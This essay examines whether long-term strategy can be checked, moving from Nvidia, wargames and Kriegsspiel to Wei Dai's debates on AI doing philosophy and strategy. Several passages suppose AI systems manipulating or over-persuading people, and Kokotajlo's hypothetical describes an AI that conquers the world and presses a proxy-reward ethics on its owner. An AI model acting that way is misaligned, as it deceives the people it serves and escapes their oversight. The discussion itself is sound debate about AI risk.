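# Can long-term strategy be verified? Outcomes, tabletop exercises and the contrast with philosophy

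## What a strategy is, and what it means to check one

A strategy is a claim that a course of action, taken against other actors who respond to it, will achieve a chosen goal. A government may have a strategy for containing a rival, and a firm may have one for winning a market. Grand strategy is strategy at the highest level, where the people deciding also choose what to aim for over years or decades. Such claims are hard to check because results come late and nobody can see what a different course of action would have produced. Military staffs have worked on the problem for two centuries, largely by building games. More recently, AI researchers have taken an interest because they want to know whether they can train machines to do strategy well.

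### Goal, forecast, plan, strategy

Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish between goals, forecasts, plans and strategies. A goal is what somebody wants, a forecast is a statement about what will happen, and a plan is a list of steps. A strategy contains all three, plus the claim that the steps will lead to the goal, given what the world and the other players will do.

One example of a strategy is the chip maker Nvidia's in the mid-1990s, which Richard Rumelt, a scholar of business strategy, describes in McKinsey Quarterly's *The perils of bad strategy*. Nvidia's first product, an add-in board for personal computers, had flopped. In 1995 a rival start-up, 3Dfx Interactive, took the lead in the fast 3-D graphics chips that gamers wanted, and Intel was rumoured to be entering the market soon. Nvidia's goal was to win the race for performance. Its forecast was that 3-D graphics would keep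 improving quickly. Its plan was to run three development teams on overlapping schedules and spend heavily on simulation to avoid delays. Over time it also took back control of its driver software from the firms that made the boards. The strategy was the claim that a company releasing a better chip every six months, instead of the industry's usual eighteen, would pull ahead and that its rivals would not keep up.

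Getting one of these pieces right does not guarantee the others. Nvidia could have carried out every step on the list and still lost if Intel had matched its pace. The forecast was as true for 3Dfx as for Nvidia, but it did not determine what either company should do.

Many documents called strategies lack the joining claim, so they contain nothing to check. Rumelt mentions a small city whose strategic plan listed 47 strategies and 178 action items, of which number 122 was "create a strategic plan". Another example is International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery and trucks. Its 1979 corporate plan projected that its share of the farm-equipment market would rise from 16 to 20 per cent and that profits would recover at once. The planners did not mention the company's inefficient factories or its labour relations, which Rumelt calls the worst in American industry. After a six-month strike,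 the company began to collapse. Harvester had goals and forecasts but no account of how it would overcome its main obstacle. Rumelt argues that it is difficult or impossible to judge how good a strategy is without a definition of the obstacle.

Scholars of war disagree about what a definition of strategy should include. The standard American military formula is "ends, ways, means", and Richard Betts, in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, stays close to it by defining strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends". Cavanaugh, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects that the formula minimises the adversary. Lukas Milevski, in *Western strategy's two logics*, traces the disagreement to the classical concept, which covered both the use of means for ends and the struggle against an opponent. Modern versions tend to favour one and neglect the other. The objection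 matters for checking a strategy because an opponent, unlike a physical obstacle, may change course on learning of the plan, so a strategy's past success can cause it to fail when it is used again.

Jeffrey Meiser (2024), in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, drops the formula and calls a strategy a "theory of success", a causal explanation of why certain actions will achieve certain goals. For example, he reads the Biden administration's strategy for leaving Afghanistan as including the hypothesis that a rapid withdrawal would keep US casualties low and have no immediate effect on the country's stability. With the hypothesis stated that way, officials could have compared it, before anyone left, with the rival hypothesis that a rapid withdrawal would bring down the Afghan forces. Meiser therefore thinks people can partly test a strategy before carrying it out.

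Grand strategy is harder still to check because, as Betts points out in *The Trouble with Strategy*, it overlaps so much with policy that the two are hard to tell apart. The political scientist Barry Posen (2008) defines grand strategy as a state's theory about how to produce security for itself, which sounds as testable as any other theory. Events may show whether a state got what it aimed for, but they may not show whether it should have aimed for that.

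### Four ways to check a claim

Proof requires premises that everyone accepts and rules for moving from one line to the next. Anyone who accepts the premises and can follow the steps must accept the conclusion. Checking can take seconds, as with a finished sudoku, or many months, as with a long piece of mathematics. Only parts of a strategy can be proved. Simple arithmetic shows that three Nvidia teams that each need eighteen months, and that start six months apart, will together finish a chip every six months, but nobody can use arithmetic to work out what Intel will do.

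An outcome check compares what a forecast or plan said would happen with what did happen. Somebody has to state the claim precisely enough to make that comparison, and then wait. Intel brought out its 3-D chip in 1998 and left that business a year later, and in 2000 creditors of 3Dfx started bankruptcy proceedings. It therefore took about five years to see how Nvidia's strategy turned out, which is quick by the standards of states. Outcome checks work well for forecasts but less well for strategies, because a claim that an action will bring something about is also a claim about the counterfactual, what would have happened had the firm acted differently. Nobody observed how Nvidia would have done if it had released a chip every eighteen months. Rumelt also chose the case knowing how it ended.

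The delay also makes it harder for strategists to improve, because they need to learn whether one judgement was right in time to make the next one better. A weather forecaster gets this feedback every morning, but a minister whose policy has a twenty-year horizon will probably have left office before any arrives. The successors who receive it may face a different opponent.

Agreement among competent judges is much faster, since a panel can give its opinion in an afternoon. But there must be some reason besides their agreement to think the judges are competent, and they need to form their views separately. Strategy meetings often fail to meet both conditions. In 1992 Rumelt sat in on one at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker that was losing ground to the personal computer. In his simplified telling, one camp wanted to keep building whole systems ("Boxes"), another wanted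 to solve customers' problems for them ("Solutions"), and a third wanted to concentrate on semiconductors ("Chips"). The chief executive asked for a consensus. In head-to-head votes, Solutions would have beaten Boxes, Boxes would have beaten Chips, and Chips would have beaten Solutions, a cycle first described by the French philosopher Condorcet. Whatever the group picked, most members would have preferred one of the other options. They settled on a sentence committing DEC to high-quality products and leadership in data processing, which everyone could accept because it ruled nothing out.

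Judges may not agree even when the claim is clear. Meiser expects many readers to dispute his interpretations of Afghanistan and other cases, and he calls this healthy. He hopes his method will require people to state their assumptions and defend them, which is a more modest aim than settling who is right.

The remaining option is to try the strategy in a model or a game. This takes a description of the situation, people to play the parties, and a way to decide what their moves lead to. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of Pentagon wargaming by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that some games occupy several people around a table for a few hours, while others take months to prepare and involve hundreds. Both are short compared with the decades a grand strategy takes to play out, and a game can expose a bad assumption while there is still time to act on it. The UK Ministry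 of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes a five-month game of a war between Germany and France that Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army ran in 1905. The Admiralty had expected to need 42 ships and seven days to carry the army across the Channel. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days.

Grierson's game caught a mistake about shipping, a part of strategy that can be checked largely by arithmetic. Claims about how an enemy will behave are harder to settle with a game. Yuna Huh Wong, a wargaming researcher, argues in RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) that a game cannot prove a theory, because every model leaves out much of the world and the same players may reach a different result on another day. A believable run of play that contradicts the theory is evidence against it, and the strength of that evidence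 depends on the design of the game and the quality of the players.

### Wargames, and who decides what happens in them

A wargame is a model of a conflict in which players' decisions change what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that no single definition is generally accepted, but its working definition also centres on the players' decisions. Unlike in a field exercise, no real forces move. For Wong, an event is a wargame if at least two opposing sides have an equal opportunity to affect the result. She calls an event planning if it mostly reviews one side's procedures, and a panel discussion if the participants mostly comment as experts, outside any role.

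A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which people play the actors in a scenario and a facilitator moves events forward, though usage varies. Emergency planners use the term for a conversation about who would do what in a given emergency, with a facilitator asking the questions. One such definition, which the Naval Postgraduate School reproduces, doesn't require an opponent. GAO found that in the Pentagon the term typically refers to a structured wargame in which military staff work through scenarios to find gaps in their capabilities. On the EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* page, an editor treats "tabletop exercise" and "wargaming" as roughly synonymous and prefers the former as less militaristic. The exercise run by the team behind AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, includes opponents.

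Both formats descend from the training of Prussian officers. Chess-like war games had circulated in the German states for generations before 1811, when the Prussian official Georg Leopold von Reisswitz built one on a sand table with modelled terrain. Neither side knew the other's moves, as *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) describes. Players gave their orders to an umpire, who updated the sand table, told each commander only what a commander in that position would know, and looked up casualties in tables that allowed for terrain and firepower. In 1824 Reisswitz's son, a lieutenant, moved the game onto a map at a scale of 1:8,000 and wrote rules for almost every contingency, so that umpires could calculate the result of an engagement without argument. The chief of the general staff, Karl von Müffling, called it "training for war," and a royal decree directed every regiment to play regularly.

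Many officers disliked the game because the rules were slow and the calculations tedious. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, some players also learned to win by exploiting the rule book, at the expense of studying tactics. They were objecting to how the game handled adjudication, which means deciding what the players' moves lead to. In 1875 Klemens Wilhelm Jacob von Meckel proposed freeing the game's director from some of the rules, though not from those for the effects of fire. A year later Julius von Verdy du Vernois threw out the written rules entirely and had the umpire decide from experience, as Field Marshal Moltke had done on his staff rides, exercises in which he took officers over real ground. This became known as free Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), in contrast to the older rigid kind.

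Free adjudication was quicker and more popular, but it had weaknesses that rule books do not. According to OpAnalytics, a Canadian site on military analysis, the veterans of the wars of the 1860s and 1870s retired, and the umpires who replaced them could not rule with the same credibility. OpAnalytics adds that an umpire might feel obliged to give way to a higher-ranking player.

The trade-off remains. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, a War Room article by three staff members of the US Army War College, describes mixed results from rigid games at the college. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars there tried free adjudication, with large language models helping the umpires. Faculty decided the outcome of the big battles, while the model estimated losses and drafted reports, some of which needed correcting because it had made things up. The faculty who judged the trial a success had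 taken part in it themselves.

When a game is used to check a strategy, the method of adjudication determines what kind of evidence the game produces. A casualty table summarizes earlier outcomes, so it is reliable only as long as future wars resemble past ones. An umpire's ruling is an opinion, and its value depends on the umpire's competence. In both cases, part of the game's authority comes from another way of checking, and the game's own contribution is an opponent who is trying to win.

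### Why cheap checks matter for AI

Developers now train AI systems to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a problem many times and an automatic grader rewards the good attempts. Because this method needs a grader, Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, as a rule of thumb, that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He considers a task easy to verify when everyone agrees what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and answers can be ranked from better to worse. Sudoku is easy to check in this way, but Wei notes that a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence, would take years to test.

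Long-term strategy looks much more like the diet. Judges disagree about what a good strategy is, the outcome takes years to appear, no one can rerun history to try a different strategy, and luck makes the result a less reliable guide to the quality of the decision.

In support of the rule, Wei notes that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that a benchmark that wasn't easy to check would struggle to become popular, so part of the pattern reflects which tests people choose to build. The rule implies only that AI is harder to train directly on strategy, so AI may still improve at it. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asks where, beyond mathematics and coding, anyone can grade hard answers automatically, and how far gains in the graded areas spill over into the rest. Christian Catalini, in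 *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, names business strategy among the fields where long feedback loops prevent automated verification and bring self-improvement to a halt. His conclusion holds only if gains in the graded areas spill over little into fields like strategy.

A lack of checks also makes it hard to see whether the spillover is happening. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* warns that when a reviewer can only accept or reject a research idea, successive models may come steadily closer to the bar, but the reviewer will see no progress while all their ideas still fail. The same could happen with strategic advice. How hard strategy seems to check depends partly on what one compares it with, and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has compared it with philosophy.

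## Are strategic claims easier to check than philosophical ones?

Dai has warned for several years that AI may be worse at philosophy and long-horizon strategy than at other intellectual work. Developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data, or on tasks where feedback is fast and easy to get, and he thinks philosophy and strategy offer neither. Nobody understands very well what it means to do philosophy correctly, which makes training harder still. If he is right, mathematics, coding and the natural sciences will advance faster, and people will have powerful new technologies without comparably better advice on what to do with them.

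He also describes a worse case, in which AI sets the two fields back in absolute terms. A system that judges arguments poorly may still be excellent at producing convincing ones, or at persuading people that their own bad ideas are good. A faulty program that looks right usually fails once somebody runs it, but adopting a bad grand strategy doesn't immediately expose its flaws in the same way.

But more recently Dai suggested that AI might speed up strategy and philosophy much more than science and technology, because scientists have to wait for experimental results and strategists and philosophers seemingly don't. He wrote that he wasn't sure what this implied. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the same point about philosophy in *Can AI do philosophy?* and expects quick progress if AI can do philosophy at all.

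The warning is about accuracy and the later remark is about speed, so both could be true. People in a field that never waits for results can't use them to correct their mistakes. AI could produce a century's worth of strategic argument in a week without making readers any better at identifying the good arguments. The remark also applies less well to strategy than to philosophy. A philosopher can often work by reasoning alone, but a general needs to know facts such as how many ships will be running on the tenth day, and some of those facts can only be learned by waiting.

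Dai now suspects that strategic competence in AI may matter more than philosophical competence if nobody can pause AI development, because he has come to think humans are terrible at strategy too. He means grand strategy, since he expects AI companies to work by default on operational strategy, which helps a system finish a concrete task. Someone with a billion dollars to spend could ask a strategically competent AI what questions they should ask it, but they would still have to decide how far to trust the answer.

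### Why nobody can mark the philosopher's work

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It may work on any problem, but it is painfully slow, and humanity has spent hundreds or thousands of years on some questions without reaching a final answer. In mathematics, a proof settles a dispute, perhaps after a couple more rounds of finding and fixing flaws. Dai thinks there may be no number of rounds that is always enough to settle a philosophical dispute.

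He compares philosophy to an unusual kind of computer that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has described. Unlike an ordinary computer, which prints its answer and halts, this one can go back and change what it has printed. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final output is correct, but somebody reading the output can never be sure that it won't change again. Philosophers are in a similar position, because a new argument may always turn up.

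Philosophical skill is hard to copy as well as hard to grade. Dai divides it into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to what one reads. Developers might be able to train an AI to imitate the evaluations, but they have much less data on how philosophers come up with new arguments, and nobody can observe the gradual change in a philosopher's outlook.

Dai compares AI-generated philosophy to AI-generated hands in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators at the time were known for drawing hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Good pictures of hands made up a small part of the training data, and he thinks the same is true of good philosophy. But hands are easier to fix, because anyone can recognise a bad one at a glance, the anatomy is well understood, and developers can photograph more examples. Dai later noted that generated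 hands had become a lot better, as his account predicts for a problem with quick feedback, but this doesn't test his claim about philosophy.

A commenter on the essay asked why AI systems wouldn't become competent at philosophy by default, by learning from the existing literature and from human ratings. The commenter thought people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But people notice bad mathematics because they can check it. The commenter allowed that evaluation might be the difficulty, and asked why philosophy was then a more pressing case than economic policy, where an AI could also propose things that look good but aren't. Dai replied that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. His reply addresses how much harm a mistake does, not how likely people are to notice it. By that standard,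 much of strategy is safer than philosophy, but decisions about nuclear weapons are not.

### The case for strategy, and the objections

One reason to think strategic claims are easier to check is that they predict a state of the world, such as Nvidia leading the market or the army being across the Channel in seven days. But goals rest on value judgements, and sometimes nobody can say whether a goal has been reached without settling a philosophical question. Suppose a government wants to stop AI systems from manipulating its citizens. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), counts systematic manipulation of humans by AI as a catastrophe from which humanity might not recover. He adds that philosophers poorly understand where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly qualifies, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. An official could therefore read a complete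 record of every conversation between citizens and machines and still not know whether the strategy had worked.

People can get around this by agreeing on a measurable goal beforehand. Whether the strategy will reach that goal is then a factual question, separate from whether the goal is worth reaching. This approach works well for sales of graphics chips, but much less well for grand strategy, where choosing the goal is part of the job.

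People can also observe the predicted state when it comes, whereas philosophers have no such date to wait for. But the result may come too late for the strategist to use, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different strategy. Much can remain unsettled even afterwards, as the history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, shows. In its early years, MIRI aimed to build a "Friendly AI", a self-improving system with good goals. Dai opposed this plan more than twelve years before he reopened the argument in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). By then MIRI had long since abandoned it, mainly because the technical problem had proved so hard.

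The people who replied disagreed even about what the plan had been. One, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, doubted that the institute had meant to build such a system and use it to take over the world. Another pointed to a video, online since 2011, in which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says that somebody has to build a Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us." Dai maintained that the plan was bad for reasons anyone could have seen at the time, such as the danger of a small team working quickly and secretly on controversial philosophy.

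Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a list of defects could not show this. As he understood it, the plan's defenders had always called it a very bad plan that was better than every other, so a critic had to compare it with an alternative. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses to work on the problem. Byrnes expected the extra geniuses to speed up dangerous research as much as safety research, so that the world would reach the same situation sooner. Nobody tried Dai's alternative, so we don't know whether Byrnes was right. The participants had fourteen years of hindsight on some of these questions, and they used it mostly to argue about premises, much as philosophers do.

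Strategists can also rehearse parts of a strategy in a game, which gives them a result to examine before the real outcome. Their advantage over philosophers is that some of the umpire's rulings rest on measurements, such as sailing times, although others, such as whether an ally will honour a treaty, rest on judgement. Live opponents are not unique to wargames, since philosophers also face them when they present papers at seminars. How far a game's result holds outside the game depends on its design.

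The last part of the case is that most philosophical claims predict no observation. Thane Ruthenis goes further in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, arguing that philosophy has no proper definition by which to judge whether an attempt at it succeeded or failed. This is a fair description of the open questions, but it leaves out the checks philosophers do have and the questions they have already answered.

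### What philosophers can check at once

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Anybody trained in logic can test a short argument for validity in minutes, and a computer can test a long one if somebody writes it out formally. Philosophers can also test a set of principles for consistency without waiting years for outcomes. If the set contradicts itself, at least one of the principles is false.

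A single example can also defeat a philosophical theory. Carlsmith mentions the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief. A man who looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago might believe, correctly and with good reason, that it is three o'clock, but most people would not say that he knows it. Few strategic theories can be challenged so quickly. The check does rely on people's shared reaction to the example, and someone who insists that the man knows the time has not made a logical error.

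Checking validity has a similar limit. Someone who dislikes the conclusion of a valid argument can reject a premise, and philosophers often do. The check is useful because it shows what they would have to give up, but they must still decide whether to do so. Meiser's method for strategy likewise makes people state their assumptions without settling which are true.

Philosophy's record also looks worse than it is because its successes often become separate fields. Ruthenis lists physics, which began as natural philosophy, along with economics and psychology. A commenter on Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) observes that once a question gets a definite answer, it counts as mathematics or science instead of philosophy. Philosophy today therefore consists partly of questions that nobody has found a way to check. Similarly, once staff officers can calculate shipping, they call it logistics,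 and they use "strategy" for the parts they can't calculate.

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks people exaggerate the difference. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out his view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. In his view, philosophers make progress in small steps, through the work of thousands of researchers. According to the talk abstract *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), he also wants philosophers to build formal models where they can, because a model makes a range of predictions that people can test. If he is right, an AI that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too.

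Dai answers that mathematics and science have formal accounts of what counts as good work, and philosophy has nothing close to one. He points to logic and set theory for mathematics and, for science, to Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from data that favours simpler explanations. He admits that both are far from perfect. The essay on Williamson tentatively sides with Dai, and the asymmetry seems hard to explain if philosophy is just another science. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, writing in the journal *Metaphilosophy*, are more hopeful and argue that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did. They may be right that the tools will help with objections and formalisation. Their dispute with Dai is over whether anyone could then tell which of the resulting conclusions were true.

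### Four claims

The differences are easier to see in particular claims than in whole fields.

In 1946 and 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan argued that if the United States patiently resisted Soviet expansion, Soviet power would eventually break up or mellow. He was predicting that the West could keep up this policy for longer than the Soviet system could last, and the Soviet Union did dissolve in December 1991. His claim that containment would help to bring this about is harder to check, because we can't observe what would have happened under a gentler policy, and the Soviet economy might have failed then too. Historians can still find evidence in the minutes of Soviet meetings, which show what the leaders feared and what they thought they could afford, whereas philosophers have no comparable records about the nature of goodness.

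Almost everyone accepts the goal behind the claim that a pause in AI development would lower the risk of human extinction, so value judgements cause little trouble at first, but the claim is hard to check by observation. Suppose the risk without a pause is 10 per cent, and a pause either cuts it to 5 per cent or makes no difference. Extinction would be stronger evidence than survival about which hypothesis is true, but nobody would be left to use it. If the world pauses and humanity survives, survival has a probability of 0.95 under the first hypothesis and 0.90 under the second, so it favours the first by a ratio of about 1.06. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would now put the first at 51 per cent.

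Smaller claims within this one can be checked. Dai argues that an early pause would make a later one easier by setting a precedent and building the institutions. The opposing view is that a pause would do much more good, perhaps ten times as much, once AI systems can help with safety research. People could measure how much useful safety research AI systems do at each stage and see whether governments that had paused once were readier to pause again. They would still have to use judgement to combine the answers into an estimate of the risk. Although the claim about a pause is strategic, the final outcome provides almost as little evidence about it as about many philosophical claims.

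*One should take one box in Newcomb's problem.* The physicist William Newcomb devised this puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A predictor who is nearly always right has put two boxes in front of you, one transparent and one opaque. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that you would take both. The predictor has already made the prediction and left.

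The argument for taking one box is that it yields more on average. If the prediction is correct with probability *p*, people who take one box receive an average of 1,000,000 × *p* dollars, and people who take both receive 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*). With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, that is $990,000 against $11,000. The argument holds whenever *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. The argument for taking both is that your choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box, so either way you get $1,000 more by taking both.

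Running Newcomb's problem as an experiment and counting the money would not settle whether to take one box or both, because both sides can agree that one-boxers end up richer. In the discussion of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, one commenter was baffled by somebody who conceded this and still argued for taking both boxes. Another replied that the fact is practically in the statement of the problem, so two-boxers already know it. Two-boxers hold that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly, and that the reward is out of reach by the time the boxes are on the table. Some add an argument about free will. If their choice is perfectly predictable, they are not free to make it, so they consider only the case in which they are free, and there they may as well take the extra $1,000.

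The two sides agree on how much money each person will receive. They disagree about whether the rational act is the one associated with the best results or the one that causes them, and observing more payouts wouldn't settle that. In the case of containment, by contrast, nobody in 1947 knew what would happen to the Soviet Union, but most people agreed that its collapse would count in Kennan's favour.

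Two people could agree on how many human beings there will be and exactly how happy each of them will be, and still disagree about whether a larger happy population is better than a smaller one. That claim can therefore be checked only by reasoning, though there is a fair amount of such checking. On one theory, the better population is the one with the larger total welfare. Ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, have a total of 1,000 billion. The theory implies that the second world is better, which many people find hard to accept.

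Going by average welfare avoids that result, but it can count adding suffering people as an improvement. If a million people are in torment, at −100 each, and another million are added at −90, the average rises from −100 to −95, although the only change is that a million more people are suffering. Bentham's Bulldog says philosophers plausibly know by now that the average view is false. If so, they learned this without observation. But rejecting one theory doesn't establish its rival, and some philosophers reject both.

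Strategists can't entirely avoid the question either. How much a government should sacrifice to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point depends partly on whether it counts the people who would otherwise never be born.

### Simulated civilisations

Dai has proposed something like a wargame for philosophy. He imagines a person or civilisation with an obedient AI and enormous computing power, but little philosophical ability. Either the AI also lacks that ability, or nobody can be sure that it won't talk its owners into things. Dai suggests using the computing power to simulate a wide range of civilisations, letting each of them do philosophy, and then studying their conclusions. The civilisations vary so that they don't all fall into the same mental traps.

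He would first put the civilisations' conclusions into a secure database and use simple programs to collect statistics from it. Reading the arguments would come later, because some of them might be harmful or unreasonably persuasive. The statistics would show how many civilisations think they have solved ethics or the theory of rational choice, whether their solutions fall into two clusters or two hundred, and whether certain kinds of mind tend to reach certain conclusions. The owners could then decide which ideas looked safe and promising enough to read.

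Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied by adding detail to the scenario. The AI has conquered the world on its owner's behalf and awaits instructions. When the owner asks about ethics, it says that only minimising suffering matters, but further questions show that by "suffering" it means roughly the error score from its own training. The owner stops asking for fear of being persuaded. Kokotajlo recalled an older idea for such situations, in which the AI predicts what the owner would conclude with more intelligence and time. He also understood Dai to want a list of promising arguments from the simulations, and asked why an AI that could be trusted to choose them couldn't be trusted to do the reasoning itself. He suggested that it could spend ten thousand years on philosophy, using only methods its owner would accept.

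Dai answered that he wanted statistics first, not a list, and that these needed only simple programs. As for predicting what the owner would conclude, he thought he might be too biased to be a good starting point. These replies answer part of Kokotajlo's objection. But someone also has to build the simulated civilisations, and if the AI does, they may all share its blind spots.

Another commenter thought the situation improbable because the civilisation would have to be bad at philosophy yet wise enough to know it, and so well coordinated that nobody had already built an AI to rule over everyone. Dai thought that even very competent civilisations would want the extra check, since thousands of simulations would use few resources compared with a universe wasted on a philosophical mistake.

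The scheme resembles a wargame in that separate groups face the same problem, the organisers can run it many times, and the pattern across runs matters more than any single run. But it has no equivalent of adjudication. An umpire with a casualty table can tell a commander that an attack has failed, whereas no event in a simulated civilisation shows that its ethics are mistaken. The organisers would learn how widely various minds agree. Simulation might ensure that those minds form their views separately, but somebody would still need a reason to think they were competent.

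Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, has a proposal that could provide one, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason by different rules, with one perhaps giving more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. They would see which rules produced the most accurate answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then ask the AIs that used those rules the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan but admits that it may not work, because getting ethics right may depend on starting from the right intuitions, which success in physics doesn't guarantee. The plan looks better suited to strategy. Forecasts about wars and elections are close to what a strategist needs to know, so a good forecasting record should carry over better to strategy than to philosophy.

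In a different plan, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people recognising better philosophy than they can produce. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that this repeated self-evaluation works well enough. A small error in the human philosophers' taste could pass to every later generation of AIs, and no outcome at any stage would expose it.

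### How much philosophy a strategist needs

If good strategy depended on getting the philosophy right, it would have all of these problems too. Dai leans towards thinking it does. He writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require understanding how philosophical reasoning works, and that gaining this understanding could take several decades.

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably needs right answers about consciousness, ethics and rational choice, but he thinks that for now people need only take the next few steps well, without having those answers or even knowing what procedure would lead to them. People often get philosophical questions wrong and carry on, so he worries mainly about mistakes that can't be reversed. His main example, which also concerns Dai, is manipulation by AI systems, because the people manipulated might no longer be able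 to notice the error. A commenter on Dai's essay about hands thought humanity only needed to avoid losing control, since it could then take as long as it liked over philosophy. That would make most of the problem strategic again, though Carlsmith's example suggests that people can't always tell whether they have lost control without doing some philosophy first.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagrees with Dai more broadly. He distinguishes precise reasoning about which outcomes to aim for from reliance on rules of thumb that seem good almost whatever happens, such as upholding democracy, protecting free speech and resisting expansionist powers. People arrive at these rules from many different starting points, and he thinks they often need to follow them without knowing exactly why they work. He also notes that the people who committed too early to detailed systems of value, such as communism,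 have tended to be intellectuals. He therefore thinks it quite possible that the world would be better off with less philosophy.

Dai replied that he meant careful philosophy, and that most of what has been called philosophy was not careful. Ngo suspected that this made the claim too easy to defend, and asked for the historical cases where careful reasoning, or the lack of it, had made the most difference. Dai's examples of harm from careless reasoning included social Darwinism and revolutions based on flawed ideologies. He listed the spread of the idea of moral uncertainty as a benefit of careful reasoning, because he thinks it has made AI researchers less inclined to build one supposedly true morality into their systems.

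In a separate exchange, Ngo asked what had gone most right in the world and how this sort of reasoning had contributed. Dai cited the influence of economics on property rights and markets, and the game theory of nuclear deterrence, which he credited with helping to prevent a large-scale war so far. He added that good examples were hard to find because humans are so bad at this sort of reasoning.

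In the same reply, Dai granted that virtues and moral rules probably worked better in the past, when the world changed slowly and people had time to learn from their mistakes and adjust the rules. He doubted that virtues can produce consistently good strategies at the first attempt in a fast-changing world. On this account, Ngo's rules have passed very many outcome checks, but all under conditions that may be about to end. Explicit reasoning about grand strategy has passed fewer such checks.

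Ngo replied that if people are very bad at this kind of reasoning, as Dai admitted, they should look for strategies that don't require much of it. Ngo also argued that humanity had solved many big problems without much of it.

They did not settle the historical cases either. Of the successes Dai had named, Ngo found the influence of economics the most convincing, but he was unsure whether game theory had made nuclear war less likely or more. John von Neumann, who helped found the subject, was very aggressive, and the doctrine of mutual destruction may have given governments an excuse to stockpile weapons. As far as Ngo could remember, the Soviets didn't really have the theory. Each of them can explain why nuclear war didn't happen, so its absence doesn't show whether game theory helped.

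## Why one outcome says little about the plan behind it

Most strategic outcomes are about as hard to interpret as the absence of nuclear war, for three reasons. Nobody sees what would have happened under a different plan. Luck affects the result as well as skill. And people make too few big plans for the luck to average out.

### The course not taken

A plan's goal can be met even if the plan contributed nothing, and the best available plan can still fail.

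In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, and Iraq never built a nuclear weapon. Defenders of the raid say it kept Saddam Hussein from getting the bomb. Critics say the reactor was badly suited to making material for weapons, and the raid led Saddam to start a bigger, secret programme, which ended only after he invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The two sides largely agree about what happened after 1981 but disagree about what Iraq would have done with the reactor intact.

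Medical researchers also learn little about a drug from a single patient, but they can give it to a random half of several thousand patients and compare the averages. Strategists can't run that comparison for the Iraq War because it happened only once.

Some sceptics go further and say that effective strategy is impossible, because war is too complex and uncertain. Betts's *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000) examines ten such criticisms and responds to each. Britain's decision to fight on in 1940 shows why they are hard to dismiss. The government hoped that blockade, bombing and revolts in the occupied countries would defeat Germany. Germany's defeat depended far more on the armies of the Soviet Union and the United States, which both entered the war in 1941. Britain got the victory it wanted, but largely by a different route from the one it had planned. A sceptic would call that luck, though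 a defender could reply that only a country still in the war can benefit from an enemy's blunders, and that Churchill had some reason to expect them.

Betts accepts much of the sceptics' case and concludes that any particular strategy has weak prospects at best. But he thinks sensible strategy is possible, though difficult and risky, and that a government without one has no grounds for believing that force will achieve enough to justify its use. He later raised the same question about longer-range plans in *Is Grand Strategy an Illusion?* (2021). His answer gives governments a reason to keep attempting strategy and to be slow to go to war, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a victory was due to the strategy.

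### Judging a decision when you know how it ended

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result, even when they have all the information the decision-maker had. This is called outcome bias, and Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988).

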